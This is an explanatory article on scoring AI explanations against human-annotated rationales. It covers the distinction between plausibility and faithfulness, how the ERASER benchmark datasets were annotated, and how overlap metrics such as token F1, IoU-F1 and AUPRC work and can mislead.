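# Scoring AI explanations against human explanations, and what agreement does and does not show

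## What is being compared when an explanation is scored against a human one

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that develops ways to show people why a model gave a particular output. Researchers have published hundreds of methods for producing explanations, and they need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. A common procedure is to ask people why an answer is right, record their reasons, and score the model's explanation by how closely it matches them.

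A small case shows what goes into the comparison. A classifier, here a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, receives this review of an imaginary film by an imaginary director:

> The new Corwin film has a fine cast, but it is badly put together and the pacing is miserable.

The classifier labels the review negative, and a human reader agrees. When a researcher asks which words make it negative, the reader highlights "badly put together" and "pacing is miserable". A separate procedure then probes the classifier and highlights the words that contributed most to the negative label: "Corwin", "badly" and "miserable".

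Two of those three words fall inside the reader's selection, and "Corwin" does not. Suppose that most reviews of Corwin's films in the training data were negative, so the classifier learned to treat his name as evidence of a negative review. The procedure correctly identified the name as an influence on the classifier, but the explanation still loses marks for including it, because no sensible reader would call a director's name a reason to judge a review negative.

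The reader's explanation and the procedure's output are about different things. The reader explained why the review is negative, which depends on what the text means, while the procedure's output concerns the classifier. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation in XAI as a presentation of a model's "reasoning, functioning and/or behavior" in terms that people understand. By that definition, the reader did not explain the classifier, and could not have without looking inside it. But both produced highlighted words, so it is easy to compare the two sets and count the matches.

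### Plausibility, faithfulness and validity

One can ask at least three things about the procedure's highlights, and a single score tends to merge them.

The plausibility of an explanation is how convincing it is to people. Researchers measure it by asking people for their opinion of the explanation or by computing an agreement score, which is any number that measures how closely the explanation matches a human one.

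An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model relied on to reach its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness in these terms and argue that researchers should evaluate the two separately. The vocabulary is still not standard. Other authors write "persuasiveness" for plausibility and "fidelity" for faithfulness, and Nauta and colleagues use "Coherence" and "Correctness".

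An explanation is valid, as the word is used here, if its reasons are true and count in favour of the answer, whoever or whatever relied on them. Matching a human explanation doesn't guarantee validity, because people also give bad reasons. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), annotators labelled film reviews and highlighted their evidence. In four cases, one annotator marked a passage as evidence that a review was positive, while another, who had wrongly judged the review negative, marked part of the same passage as evidence for that. One of the passages begins "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". A machine that highlighted "numerous flaws" as evidence of a negative review would agree with a human annotator but still be wrong about the review.

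The following cases show how the answers come apart. All but one concern the Corwin review.

| Case | Plausible? | Faithful? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation highlights "badly put together" and "pacing is miserable", and the classifier relied on those words. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The explanation highlights the same words, but the classifier relied on "Corwin". | Yes | No | Yes |
| The explanation highlights "Corwin", and the classifier relied on the name. | No | Yes | No |
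| The human reader marked only "badly put together". The explanation highlights "miserable", and the classifier relied on that word. | No by agreement score, yes if people judge it directly | Yes | Yes |
| The classifier labels the "numerous flaws" review negative. The explanation highlights those two words, and the classifier relied on them. | Yes, to a hurried reader | Yes | No |
| A written explanation gives wooden dialogue as the reason. The review never mentions dialogue. | Yes, until someone checks the review | No | No |

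An agreement score measures only plausibility. If the explanation highlights the two complaints, it scores the same whether the classifier relied on them or on the director's name, because the calculation doesn't use the classifier.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. A highlight on "Corwin" scores badly because the classifier has learned something silly, but a highlight on "miserable" does too if the human reader stopped after one complaint, which is no fault of the classifier or the explanation. In its online catalogue of evaluation methods, DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, notes that models may learn spurious correlations and may also find valid reasons that the human annotators did not give. The catalogue therefore treats human annotations as a test of plausibility. It reserves the test of faithfulness for synthetic data, where the dataset's designers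 decide in advance which features determine the answer. Even that test assumes that a model with accurate predictions has learned the intended rule.

The "numerous flaws" case has the most obvious potential for harm. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) introduces the term "misleading explanations" for plausible explanations of wrong decisions. The explanation in this case is also faithful, so a test of faithfulness alone would not catch the problem, and someone has to check the decision itself.

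### The kinds of explanation

A rationale is the set of reasons for an answer, and its two main forms are highlights and free text. A highlight consists of words or sentences selected from the input, like the reader's two phrases. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) uses "rationale" only for highlights, which it describes as "snippets that support outputs". A free-text explanation gives the reasons in ordinary sentences: "The reviewer likes the actors but finds the film clumsy and slow." Unlike a highlight, free text can connect reasons to each other and bring in knowledge from outside the input. It can also add a reason the review never gives, such as wooden dialogue. Researchers score a machine's explanation against a human rationale of either form, called the reference rationale.

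Machine highlights often come from an attribution method, a procedure that scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly, so they require a model whose internal calculations allow this. LIME, another widely used method, requires only the model's predictions. It makes many altered copies of the input, such as copies of the Corwin review with different words missing, records the classifier's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to those predictions. If the negative label tends to weaken when "Corwin" is absent, the simple model gives "Corwin" a large weight, which is the word's score. Researchers use the highest-scoring words as the highlight.

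Attribution methods at least start from the model's behaviour, though they can approximate it poorly. Self-explanations, which a language model writes or highlights for its own answers, are less closely tied to that behaviour, and the model produces them in the same way as any other output. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a similar weakness in an older approach, where a separate text generator learns from human-written explanations and then explains a model's decisions. The generator learns to sound like a person giving reasons, but nothing in its training guarantees that its explanations are faithful.

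### From training aid to yardstick

Zaidan and colleagues collected highlights in 2007 to train better classifiers from less data. They had no machine explanations to score. An annotator who has read a review closely enough to label it has usually noticed the evidence already, so they proposed that the annotator also mark that evidence to give the learning program the reasons for the label.

Their method built on the support vector machine, a standard classifier that, in their setup, gives every word a weight and adds the weights up. For each highlighted phrase they made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted, and they required the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy. In symbols, the requirement is

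$$(w \cdot x - w \cdot v)\, y \ge \mu$$

Here $w$ is the list of word weights, $x$ records which words the review contains, $v$ records the same for the copy, and $y$ is $+1$ for a positive review and $-1$ for a negative one. $\mu$ sets how large the gap in confidence should be. The program may miss this target for some phrases, with a penalty. For "badly put together", the requirement means roughly that the weights of the three words must add up to a clear push toward the negative label. The annotator's input places no such requirement on the weight of the name "Corwin".

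With the largest training set, using the annotator's highlighted phrases in training raised accuracy on 200 test reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on parts of the reviews. A classifier trained on reviews without the highlighted phrases did much worse than one trained on whole reviews, so the annotator had evidently found much of the usable evidence. But the unhighlighted words also carried information about the label, and a classifier could legitimately learn from them. A faithful explanation of such a classifier would have to include some of those words, which matters when highlights are used as the standard for explanations.

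This early work used the highlights as information about film reviews and tested whether the classifier got more reviews right. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) took broadly the same approach. It built a statistical model of how an annotator chooses what to highlight and used it to learn better word weights.

The use of human rationales changed as neural networks replaced classifiers whose weights people could read. Researchers began to build models that produce rationales along with their answers. In 2016, Lei and colleagues proposed training two networks together, one that selects words from the input and one that predicts from those words alone. Strout and colleagues reported in 2019 that people preferred a network's rationales when it had been trained on human ones. By then researchers commonly judged machine rationales against human ones, but different groups used different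 datasets and measures, so their results were hard to compare.

To try to fix that, DeYoung and colleagues released the ERASER benchmark in 2019 and published it at a conference in 2020. It put seven existing datasets of human highlights in one format, with a shared set of scores. They described agreement as a measure of plausibility that does not settle whether a model relied on the highlighted words, and they added separate scores for faithfulness. One of these scores deletes the machine's highlights and records how far the model's confidence falls. Zaidan and colleagues had used deletion in 2007 for a different purpose, removing a person's highlights to teach a classifier.

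### How common the practice became

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reports that 68 of 181 papers (37.6%) that introduced a new explanation method and evaluated it with numbers used plausibility as a criterion. It calls plausibility the top choice among twelve criteria. The figures come from the review by Nauta and colleagues.

That review covers papers from 2014 to 2020 at twelve leading computer science conferences. A search of titles for words such as "explain" and "interpret" returned 606 papers, of which 312 introduced a method for explaining a machine learning model. Of those 312, 181 (58%) contained a quantitative evaluation. Nauta and colleagues sorted the evaluations in the 312 papers by twelve properties that a good explanation might have. The property closest to plausibility is Coherence, the fit between an explanation and people's prior knowledge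 and beliefs.

Coherence covers agreement with other, established explanation methods as well as with human rationales, so the 68 papers need not all have used human reasons. Nauta and colleagues name both Coherence and output-completeness, the extent to which an explanation accounts for the model's output, as the properties that papers evaluated most often. Correctness, their term for faithfulness, ranks below both.

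Perhaps more worrying, few papers measured several properties at once. Of the 181 papers, 73 measured only one property, often Coherence, and another 56 measured two. An author who reports only Coherence has shown that the explanations look right, but not whether they describe the model.

The 68 papers are about 22% of all 312. That figure understates how much the field relied on human expectations, because a third of the papers offered no evaluation beyond examples. A reader who looks at a few well-chosen highlights and finds them sensible is also judging plausibility, but without scoring it. Nauta and colleagues found that relying on examples alone was declining by 2020, while quantitative evaluation was slowly spreading.

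Researchers continued to compare explanations with human annotations after the period the review covered. DFKI's catalogue lists nearly seventy papers, dated 2013 to 2024, that used such annotations. In some of these studies, people explicitly justified their decisions. In others, the researchers reused annotations made for another purpose, such as boxes drawn around objects in photographs, and treated them as a stand-in for human reasons. A high score against these boxes means that the explanation pointed at the object, but doesn't show that it matched a reason anyone gave.

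## How human rationales are collected, and what ERASER contains

A score against human reasons depends on many decisions about how to collect those reasons. When Zaidan and colleagues collected highlights for film reviews in 2007, one of them highlighted 1,800 reviews, knowing whether each reviewer had recommended the film and having to justify that verdict. Under the guidelines, annotators had to mark the most important words and phrases, meaning those that indicated a reader should see the film or avoid it, but they did not have to mark everything. According to the guidelines, anyone who kept returning to a paragraph for more evidence was "probably doing too much work", and annotators could skim the plot summary.

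The author marked an average of 8.55 passages per review. Four people who annotated smaller samples in the same study averaged between 5 and 11, so even with guidance on how much to mark, some marked about twice as many passages as others.

### Who annotates, and what they know

Showing annotators the label first has the advantage that every rationale supports the official answer, but it also means that annotators are arguing for a conclusion somebody else reached. *Explaining Why* (Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people can do this easily. In its experiment, 332 people labelled the same ten film reviews. Most participants highlighted support for the label they had chosen, and some also had to highlight support for the label they had rejected. Depending on the instructions, the median participant marked 3.5% to 4.8% of the words for the rejected label, compared with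 10.3% to 12.9% for the chosen one.

Many of those words were probably real evidence, since bad reviews often contain some praise. But participants marked other words as both praise and criticism. In "not very interesting", for example, a participant could mark the whole phrase as criticism and "interesting" as praise. In two of the three groups that marked both sides, more than 70% of participants used the same word for both at least once. A rationale written for a given label is therefore an argument for that label, and the annotator might have judged the text differently without being given one.

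Annotators also differ in what they know about the subject. Any fluent reader can annotate a film review, but a report of a medical trial is hard for a layperson to understand. The ERASER benchmark includes such reports, and DeYoung and colleagues hired medical professionals to annotate some of them. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) notes that legal scholars might mark different evidence in texts on forced labour than the study's annotators did.

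### The seven datasets

The table describes ERASER's datasets. A token is a word or a punctuation mark, and the sizes are rounded totals for training, validation and test data.

| Dataset | Task | Items | Average text length in tokens | Unit marked | Exhaustive annotation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a trial report says that a treatment significantly raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 9,900 | 4,761 | Passages of about 40 tokens | Only for part of the validation and test data, added by ERASER |
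| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 10,700 | 3,583 | One passage of about 110 tokens | Only for 199 test articles, added by ERASER |
| Movie Reviews | Label a film review positive or negative | 2,000 | 774 | Words and phrases | Only for the 200 test reviews and some validation reviews, added by ERASER |
| FEVER | Decide whether a Wikipedia text supports or refutes a claim | 110,200 | 327 | Sentences | More or less, though this is disputed |
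| MultiRC | Decide whether a proposed answer to a question about a text is true | 32,100 | 303 | Sentences | More or less |
| CoS-E | Choose one of five answers to a commonsense question | 10,900 | 28 | Short snippets | More or less |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 568,900 | 16 | Words | More or less |

The "rationales" in these datasets mark different kinds of things. In Movie Reviews, a person picked out reasons for a verdict. In most of BoolQ, nobody highlighted anything for ERASER. The original dataset paired each question with a Wikipedia passage but did not preserve the full articles, so DeYoung and colleagues searched a December 2018 Wikipedia archive for the paragraph closest to each passage and dropped the question if the match was poor. The matched paragraph became the reference rationale. It is a hundred or so tokens long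 and contains the answer, along with plenty of text that has no bearing on it.

Answering a MultiRC question requires information from several sentences, and those sentences form the question's rationale. Each question has several proposed answers, some true and some false, and all of them share the same rationale. The rationale therefore shows where to find the relevant information, but not why one answer is right and another wrong.

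The choice of unit also affects agreement. When the reference consists of sentences, every word in a marked sentence counts as evidence, including "the" and "of". If a model picks out only the decisive date in a FEVER sentence, that date is arguably a better explanation than the whole sentence, but it matches only a small part of the reference.

ERASER collected new, exhaustive highlights for three of the datasets. DeYoung and colleagues hired two fluent English speakers to annotate each of the 200 test reviews, which took about five minutes per review, and compared each annotator's first six reviews with their own annotations. Four medical professionals annotated trial reports, which took about 31 minutes and cost about $13 per report. Only one of them read each report, because DeYoung and colleagues thought their expertise made a second reader unnecessary. For BoolQ, three workers on Amazon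 Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, annotated each of 199 articles. They earned $1.50 per article and took 21 minutes on average, or little more than $4 an hour. DeYoung and colleagues had not expected the task to take so long and describe the low rate as unintended, but it gives workers a reason to stop before they have found all the evidence.

### How instructions shape the result

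e-SNLI shows how directly a rule about highlighting can determine the reference. Each item consists of two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis. The hypothesis may follow from the premise (entailment), contradict it, or do neither (neutral). Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, showed annotators the label and asked them first to highlight the words they considered essential to it, and then to write an explanation using some of those words. The rules for highlighting differed by label:

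- For entailment, annotators had to mark at least one word in the premise.
- For contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence.
- For neutral pairs, they could mark words only in the hypothesis.

Camburu and colleagues introduced the last rule to stress that the relation runs in one direction and to stop workers from confusing the two sentences. The rule also excludes words that people use as reasons. In one example, the premise describes a laughing child in a swing with a woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The written explanation is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." The annotator could not highlight "child" or "woman" because they occur only in the premise. A model that highlights "woman" and "mother" is therefore penalized for "woman", although the annotator gave the same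 reason in writing.

The annotation rules visibly affect the data. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found that annotators highlighted close to 40% of the words in entailment pairs but only 16% in neutral pairs. Part of that gap may come from the task rather than the rules, because a neutral label often depends on information missing from the premise, which annotators can't highlight.

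The same difficulty is more extreme in WikiAttack, a dataset outside ERASER of comments by Wikipedia editors. Annotators highlighted all the personal attacks in 1,049 comments. On average, they marked 35% of the words in comments with an attack and under 5% in harmless comments, because there was nothing to mark. An empty highlight makes sense when annotators are asked to find attacks, but it doesn't explain why a comment is harmless. It is also a poor reference for scoring, since any word a machine highlights counts as wrong. DeYoung and colleagues avoided a similar problem in FEVER by removing claims labeled "not enough information", for which the text offers no evidence either way.

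Sullivan and colleagues tested whether the wording of the request affects how much text people mark, using six versions of the instructions. One used Zaidan and colleagues' wording, which asks for the most important words and phrases. Another, from a 2020 study, asked for "ALL" the words and phrases that suggest the label. A third told participants to aim for 10% to 20% of the words. The median participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the text, depending on the version, and the differences were not statistically significant. With about 18 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

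The software had a much larger effect. Some participants could drag the mouse across a phrase to select it, while others had to click on each word. Both groups could select the same text, but the median participant marked 14.2% of the words with dragging and 5.7% without it. When the instructions also asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases", the figure fell to 4.5%.

The participants marked different words as well as fewer of them. In a review that calls its film the "worst movie I have seen", all the participants in these three groups selected "worst". Half of those who could drag selected the whole phrase, compared with three of the 18 who had to click and one of the 18 who had to click and were asked for words. Adjectives made up 17% of the words selected by participants who could drag and 37% in the group that clicked on words only.

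Suppose a machine highlights only "worst". It would score very well against the typical reference from the group that chose words by clicking, but against the full phrase it would have found one word in five. The difference in score comes entirely from how the annotators selected text with the mouse. Sullivan and colleagues studied only sentiment in ten reviews, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but few readers of a benchmark result will know whether its annotators could select text by dragging.

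### Enough evidence, or all of it

Zaidan and colleagues wanted highlights to train a classifier, so a convincing selection was enough, even if it was incomplete. Incomplete highlights are a problem when they are used as a standard for scoring explanations, because any words the annotator skipped are then counted as not being evidence.

The Corwin review contains two complaints, "badly put together" and "pacing is miserable". A machine highlights both, six words in all. If the human reader also marked both, all six words count as correct. If the reader stopped after the first, three of the six count as errors, and the machine would have scored higher by leaving out a valid reason. Incomplete annotation also distorts the share of the human-marked words that the machine finds. If the reader marked only "badly put together", a machine that highlights only that phrase scores 100%, while one that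 highlights only "pacing is miserable" scores zero, even though each found one of the two complaints. DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that this share measures how completely a machine has found the evidence only when the human has marked all of it, and that it is otherwise a noisy measure.

Their additional annotation gives some idea of how much the original annotators left out:

| | Movie Reviews, original | Movie Reviews, exhaustive | Evidence Inference, original | Evidence Inference, exhaustive |
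|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text marked | 7.45% | 19.10% | 1.38% | 4.47% |
| Passages marked per item | 7.6 | 11.8 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Average passage length in tokens | 6.6 | 12.8 | 40.3 | 35.2 |

The figures are for validation data, and the original and exhaustive annotations cover different sets of documents, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests a large penalty for highlighting all the evidence. If a model highlighted exactly the exhaustive evidence and was scored against an original reference that lay entirely inside it, about 39% of its highlighted words would count as correct in Movie Reviews and about 31% in Evidence Inference.

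The amount of marked text grew for different reasons in the two datasets. In Evidence Inference, the medical annotators marked nearly four times as many passages per question, and the passages were slightly shorter. They found evidence that the original annotation had omitted, perhaps because trial reports tend to repeat their main results. In Movie Reviews, the annotators also marked more passages and made each one about twice as long. Some of the extra text is new evidence, and some is just surrounding text that the annotators included, which a machine should not necessarily reproduce.

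The exhaustive highlights cover only the validation and test data. In the original training reviews, 9.35% of the text is marked, so a model trained on those highlights learns to select about half as much text as the exhaustive annotators did. If it then misses evidence in the test data, the reason may be that it learned to highlight as sparingly as the training annotators did.

Researchers disagree about which datasets have exhaustive rationales. DeYoung and colleagues count FEVER as already more or less exhaustive. Carton and colleagues do not, because a FEVER rationale is one continuous stretch of text and relevant facts may lie elsewhere. They do expect exhaustive highlights in e-SNLI, because its texts are short. But when collecting e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues required only one or two highlighted words, depending on the label, and noticed that annotators often gave a single argument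 in their written explanations to save effort. Annotators can also miss evidence when asked to mark all of it. Carton and colleagues show an example from WikiAttack, which used that instruction, where the annotator marked only one of two insults in a comment.

### Later datasets and drafts by language models

Several later datasets concern hate speech, where platforms may need to explain why they removed a post. HateXplain (Mathew and colleagues, 2021) contains English social media posts. Three annotators labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words behind their decision. HateBRXplain provides rationales for Brazilian Portuguese. *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) added word-level highlights for 6,004 posts in Hindi, 4,492 in Telugu and 6,334 in English, also with three annotators per post.

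Harmless posts in X-MuTeST have nothing marked, as in WikiAttack, and they make up about two thirds of the Hindi data. Rehman and colleagues found the annotators' first attempts too inconsistent, so they held further guidance sessions and had the annotators redo the work, after which agreement rose. The resulting reference is cleaner, but it reflects the annotators' training as well as their own sense of what makes a post hateful.

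Sullivan and colleagues found that highlighting reasons took participants about two and a half times as long as labelling alone. By 2026 some researchers had begun using language models to draft the reference highlights, which people then checked.

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) and *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) describe the same procedure for getting word-level highlights from a language model for two datasets: SST-2, a set of short extracts from film reviews, and CoLA, a set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The researchers first compared several language models with the human highlights in HateXplain and chose a Claude model from Anthropic. They then highlighted 30 examples from each dataset by hand and used them to choose among seven versions of the prompt. On the SST-2 examples, the best version found 77% of the words that people had marked, but people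 had not marked 42% of the words it selected. The model then annotated thousands of training examples, and the researchers kept those it also labelled correctly.

This is a reasonable shortcut for training data. The test data matter more because they supply the reference, and both papers give conflicting accounts of how they were annotated. According to the main text of both, two people annotated the test sets independently, but according to the appendices, two people verified a subset of highlights that the model had generated, 195 for SST-2 and 51 for CoLA. The full test sets in *Learning to Explain* have 436 and 161 items, respectively, and one of its tables lists the source of the rationales for both datasets as "LLM + Human".

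The two procedures would produce different kinds of reference. Someone who starts from unmarked text has to decide which words matter, while someone who checks a draft has to decide whether it is acceptable, and several quite different selections may be acceptable. Sullivan and colleagues' participants changed their selections because of a mouse function, so words that were already highlighted would probably influence people too. Two checkers who see the same draft may also agree mainly because neither changed it, which would make the reference look more reliable than it is.

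A checker can catch a wrongly highlighted word more easily than a missing one, because the wrong word is already marked. Rehman and colleagues describe a Hindi post that invites anyone who feels offended to comment, since dogs are allowed to bark. The human annotator marked the word for dogs and the expressions for taking offence and barking. The language models picked out the word for dogs but missed the other two expressions. If one of those models had drafted the reference, a checker would have had to notice that both expressions were missing and add them.

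When a model drafts the highlights and people check them, the result can fairly be called a human reference only to the extent that the checkers changed the draft or would have chosen the same words themselves. Researchers could measure this by reporting how many highlights the checkers changed and by having other people annotate a sample without seeing the draft.

An older Claude model drafted the highlights, and Mihaila and colleagues' explanation method uses a newer one to write altered versions of each text, so a high score might partly reflect tendencies the two models share. When they ran the method with Google's Gemini 3 Flash instead, it scored higher than Claude on HateXplain, where people wrote the reference (0.659 against 0.626, with 1 being a perfect ranking of the words), about the same on SST-2, and lower on CoLA (0.544 against 0.598). Shared tendencies could produce that pattern,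 but each test had only 50 items and the results with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 do not follow it, so it is still unclear whether they affect the scores.

Researchers in a neighbouring field have already used a language model to judge human annotators. *Auto-Features* (2026) describes a collection of car advertisements in which people linked phrases to standard features. The researchers had a language model annotate all 5,440 records again and compared its annotations with those of 44 annotator identities. They removed two identities that agreed poorly with the model and replaced the annotations in their 30 records with the model's. Manual review confirmed that both had misunderstood the task, so removing them was probably right. Agreement between people and the model then rose slightly, from 0.687 to 0.693, as expected, because the model's own annotations had replaced those of two annotators who disagreed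 with it.

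## How overlap with human highlights is calculated

ERASER compares the words a machine selects with the words a person highlighted as their reasons, using scores that give partial credit for overlap. DeYoung and colleagues considered the simplest rule, which gives credit only for an exact match, too harsh because one extra word spoils the match but rarely changes the meaning.

A ten-word review shows how they work:

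> The plot makes no sense whatsoever but the cast shines

The human reader marks words 3 to 6, "makes no sense whatsoever". Explanation A marks words 5 to 7, "sense whatsoever but". Explanation B marks words 4 to 6, "no sense whatsoever".

### Counting shared words

Let $H$ be the set of words the human marked and $M$ the set the machine marked. Token precision is the share of the machine's words that the human also marked. Token recall is the share of the human's words that the machine found. Token F1 combines the two and is low if either of them is low:

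$$P = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}, \qquad R = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,|M \cap H|}{|M| + |H|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of words that both marked by the number that at least one of them marked:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M \cup H|}$$

Explanation A shares two words with the human, "sense" and "whatsoever", and together they marked five different words, so its IoU is 2/5.

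| Machine marks | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | IoU | IoU above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words 5–7 (explanation A) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.40 | No |
| Words 5–6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | No |
| Words 4–7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Words 4–6 (explanation B) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | Yes |
| All ten words | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.40 | No |

ERASER's IoU F1 compares passages (unbroken runs of marked words) and counts a machine passage as a match if its IoU with any human passage is more than 0.5. Precision is the share of machine passages that match, recall is the share of human passages that the machine matched, and F1 combines them as before. With only one passage on each side, explanation A scores 0 and explanation B scores 1.

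If explanation A starts one word earlier, at "no", its token F1 rises from 0.57 to 0.75 and its IoU F1 rises from 0 to 1. The threshold is also much stricter for short passages than for long ones. In e-SNLI, the average human passage is under two words long. If the human marks one word and the machine marks that word and its neighbour, the IoU is 0.5, which does not count as a match. In the medical reports of Evidence Inference, where passages are 35 words or longer, one extra word barely affects the result.

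Scattered words score particularly badly on IoU F1. A single isolated word can match only a one-word passage, because its IoU with even a two-word passage is 0.5, which is too low to count as a match. Two systems can therefore rank in one order when the score counts words and in the opposite order when it counts passages. On Movie Reviews, DeYoung and colleagues tested two versions of the word-selecting model that Lei and colleagues had proposed in 2016. The version trained without human highlights had the higher token F1 (0.322, against 0.285), but the version trained with them had the higher IoU F1 (0.124, against 0.012).

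None of these formulas accounts for what the words mean. A machine that highlights "makes", "sense" and "whatsoever" but leaves out "no", the word that makes the phrase a complaint, has the same token F1 as explanation B, 0.86. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) describes overlap scores as proxies that can be unreasonably high when the words are similar but the meaning differs, and unreasonably low in the opposite case.

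### One name, several formulas

Researchers use the name "IoU-F1" for different quantities. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, keeps ERASER's 50% threshold. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, also mention a threshold in their main text, but their appendix gives this formula:

$$\text{IoU-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}$$

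For a single text, this is the same as token F1, because substituting the definition of IoU and simplifying gives $2|M \cap H| / (|M| + |H|)$. Muscato and colleagues apparently did not use the appendix's formula for their reported results, because their IoU-F1 and token F1 columns differ. For example, one of their models has an IoU-F1 of 0.539 and a token F1 of 0.651 on HateXplain.

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, drop the threshold. For each passage marked by the model or by a human, they find the highest IoU with any passage marked by the other. They average these values to get precision and recall, then compute F1 from the averages. The software package ferret also has no threshold, but it ignores passages and calculates one IoU from all the marked words in a text.

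| Version | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues: passages that pass the threshold | 0 | 1 |
| Muscato and colleagues, appendix formula | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Brinner and Zarrieß: average best overlap between passages | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| ferret: IoU of all marked words | 0.40 | 0.75 |

An IoU-F1 of 0.40 could therefore mean that the machine's passages typically overlap the human ones by 40%, or that the machine matched some human passages well and missed the rest.

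The score also depends on how it is averaged over texts, and ferret offers two methods. Suppose a human marks 4 words in a short text and 40 in a long one. A machine highlights the same number of words in each text, matching all 4 in the short one and 10 in the long one. Its token F1 is 1 on the short text and 0.25 on the long one, which averages 0.63. Pooling the words of both texts before calculating F1 gives 0.32, because the long text contributes ten times as many marked words.

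### What a score is worth without any skill

In the ten-word review, highlighting every word gets the same token F1 and IoU as explanation A, even though it doesn't distinguish any word from the others. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know what such an uninformative explanation would get on the same data.

If an explanation highlights the whole text, its token F1 depends on the share of words that people marked. When that share is $p$, precision is $p$ and recall is 1, so F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. This gives 0.57 when people mark 40% of the words and about 0.02 when they mark 1%.

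The early ERASER results look different next to this comparison. DeYoung and colleagues tested a pipeline they called BERT-to-BERT, built from two copies of BERT, a language model released in 2018. One copy learned from human highlights to select evidence, and the other predicted the answer from the selection alone. The pipeline selected whole sentences, except on CoS-E and e-SNLI, where it selected words. The last column below gives an estimate of the token F1 for highlighting every word, based on the average share of words marked in the training data or, for Movie Reviews, in the exhaustively annotated validation reviews.

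| Dataset | BERT-to-BERT, IoU F1 | BERT-to-BERT, token F1 | Highlighting everything, token F1 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.455 | 0.468 | 0.03 |
| BoolQ | 0.052 | 0.134 | 0.12 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.32 |
| FEVER | 0.835 | 0.812 | 0.33 |
| MultiRC | 0.416 | 0.412 | 0.30 |
| CoS-E | 0.389 | 0.519 | 0.42 |
| e-SNLI | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.43 |

The pipeline's token F1 was slightly higher on CoS-E than on Evidence Inference, but highlighting everything would score 0.42 on CoS-E and almost nothing on Evidence Inference, where the pipeline had to find a few dozen words in a report of nearly 5,000. On BoolQ, the pipeline scored barely higher than highlighting the whole text would, and on Movie Reviews it scored lower.

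Much of the failure on BoolQ and Movie Reviews comes from the length of the selection. A BoolQ reference is usually a paragraph of about 110 tokens, while the average sentence in the articles has about 20. If the pipeline picks one average sentence from the right paragraph, its precision is 1 but its recall is 0.18, which gives a token F1 of 0.31. The IoU is also 0.18, too low to count as a match.

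Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, scored the same pipeline by whole sentences, so that long sentences would not count for more than short ones. They also compared each selection only with the human rationale closest to it. In one FEVER example, the claim is that Joan Crawford had four marriages. One sentence of the text states this, and the next describes how her first three marriages and her last one ended. Either sentence is enough to support the claim, so a model that selects one of them gets a full score.

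The pipeline's F1 by this method was 0.880 on FEVER, close to its token F1 of 0.812. On Movie Reviews it was 0.717, while its token F1 was 0.145. Each review usually has several human rationales, so a model that selects one good sentence misses most of them.

These figures are now out of date. In 2020, Glockner and colleagues raised the token F1 on FEVER to 0.851 with a model that scored each sentence separately.

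### Scoring a ranking of words

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) compares an attribution method's word scores with human highlights without requiring a choice of how many words to keep. The calculation starts with only the highest-scoring word, adds the others in descending order of score, and records precision and recall at each step. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. A method that ranks every human-marked word above every other word gets an AUPRC of 1.

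Suppose a method ranks the words of the example review in this order: "no", "sense", "shines", "whatsoever", "plot", "makes", then the rest. The four words the human marked are in positions 1, 2, 4 and 6. One common way to calculate the area, known as average precision, takes the precision at each of these positions and averages them:

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{2} + \frac{3}{4} + \frac{4}{6}\right) = 0.85$$

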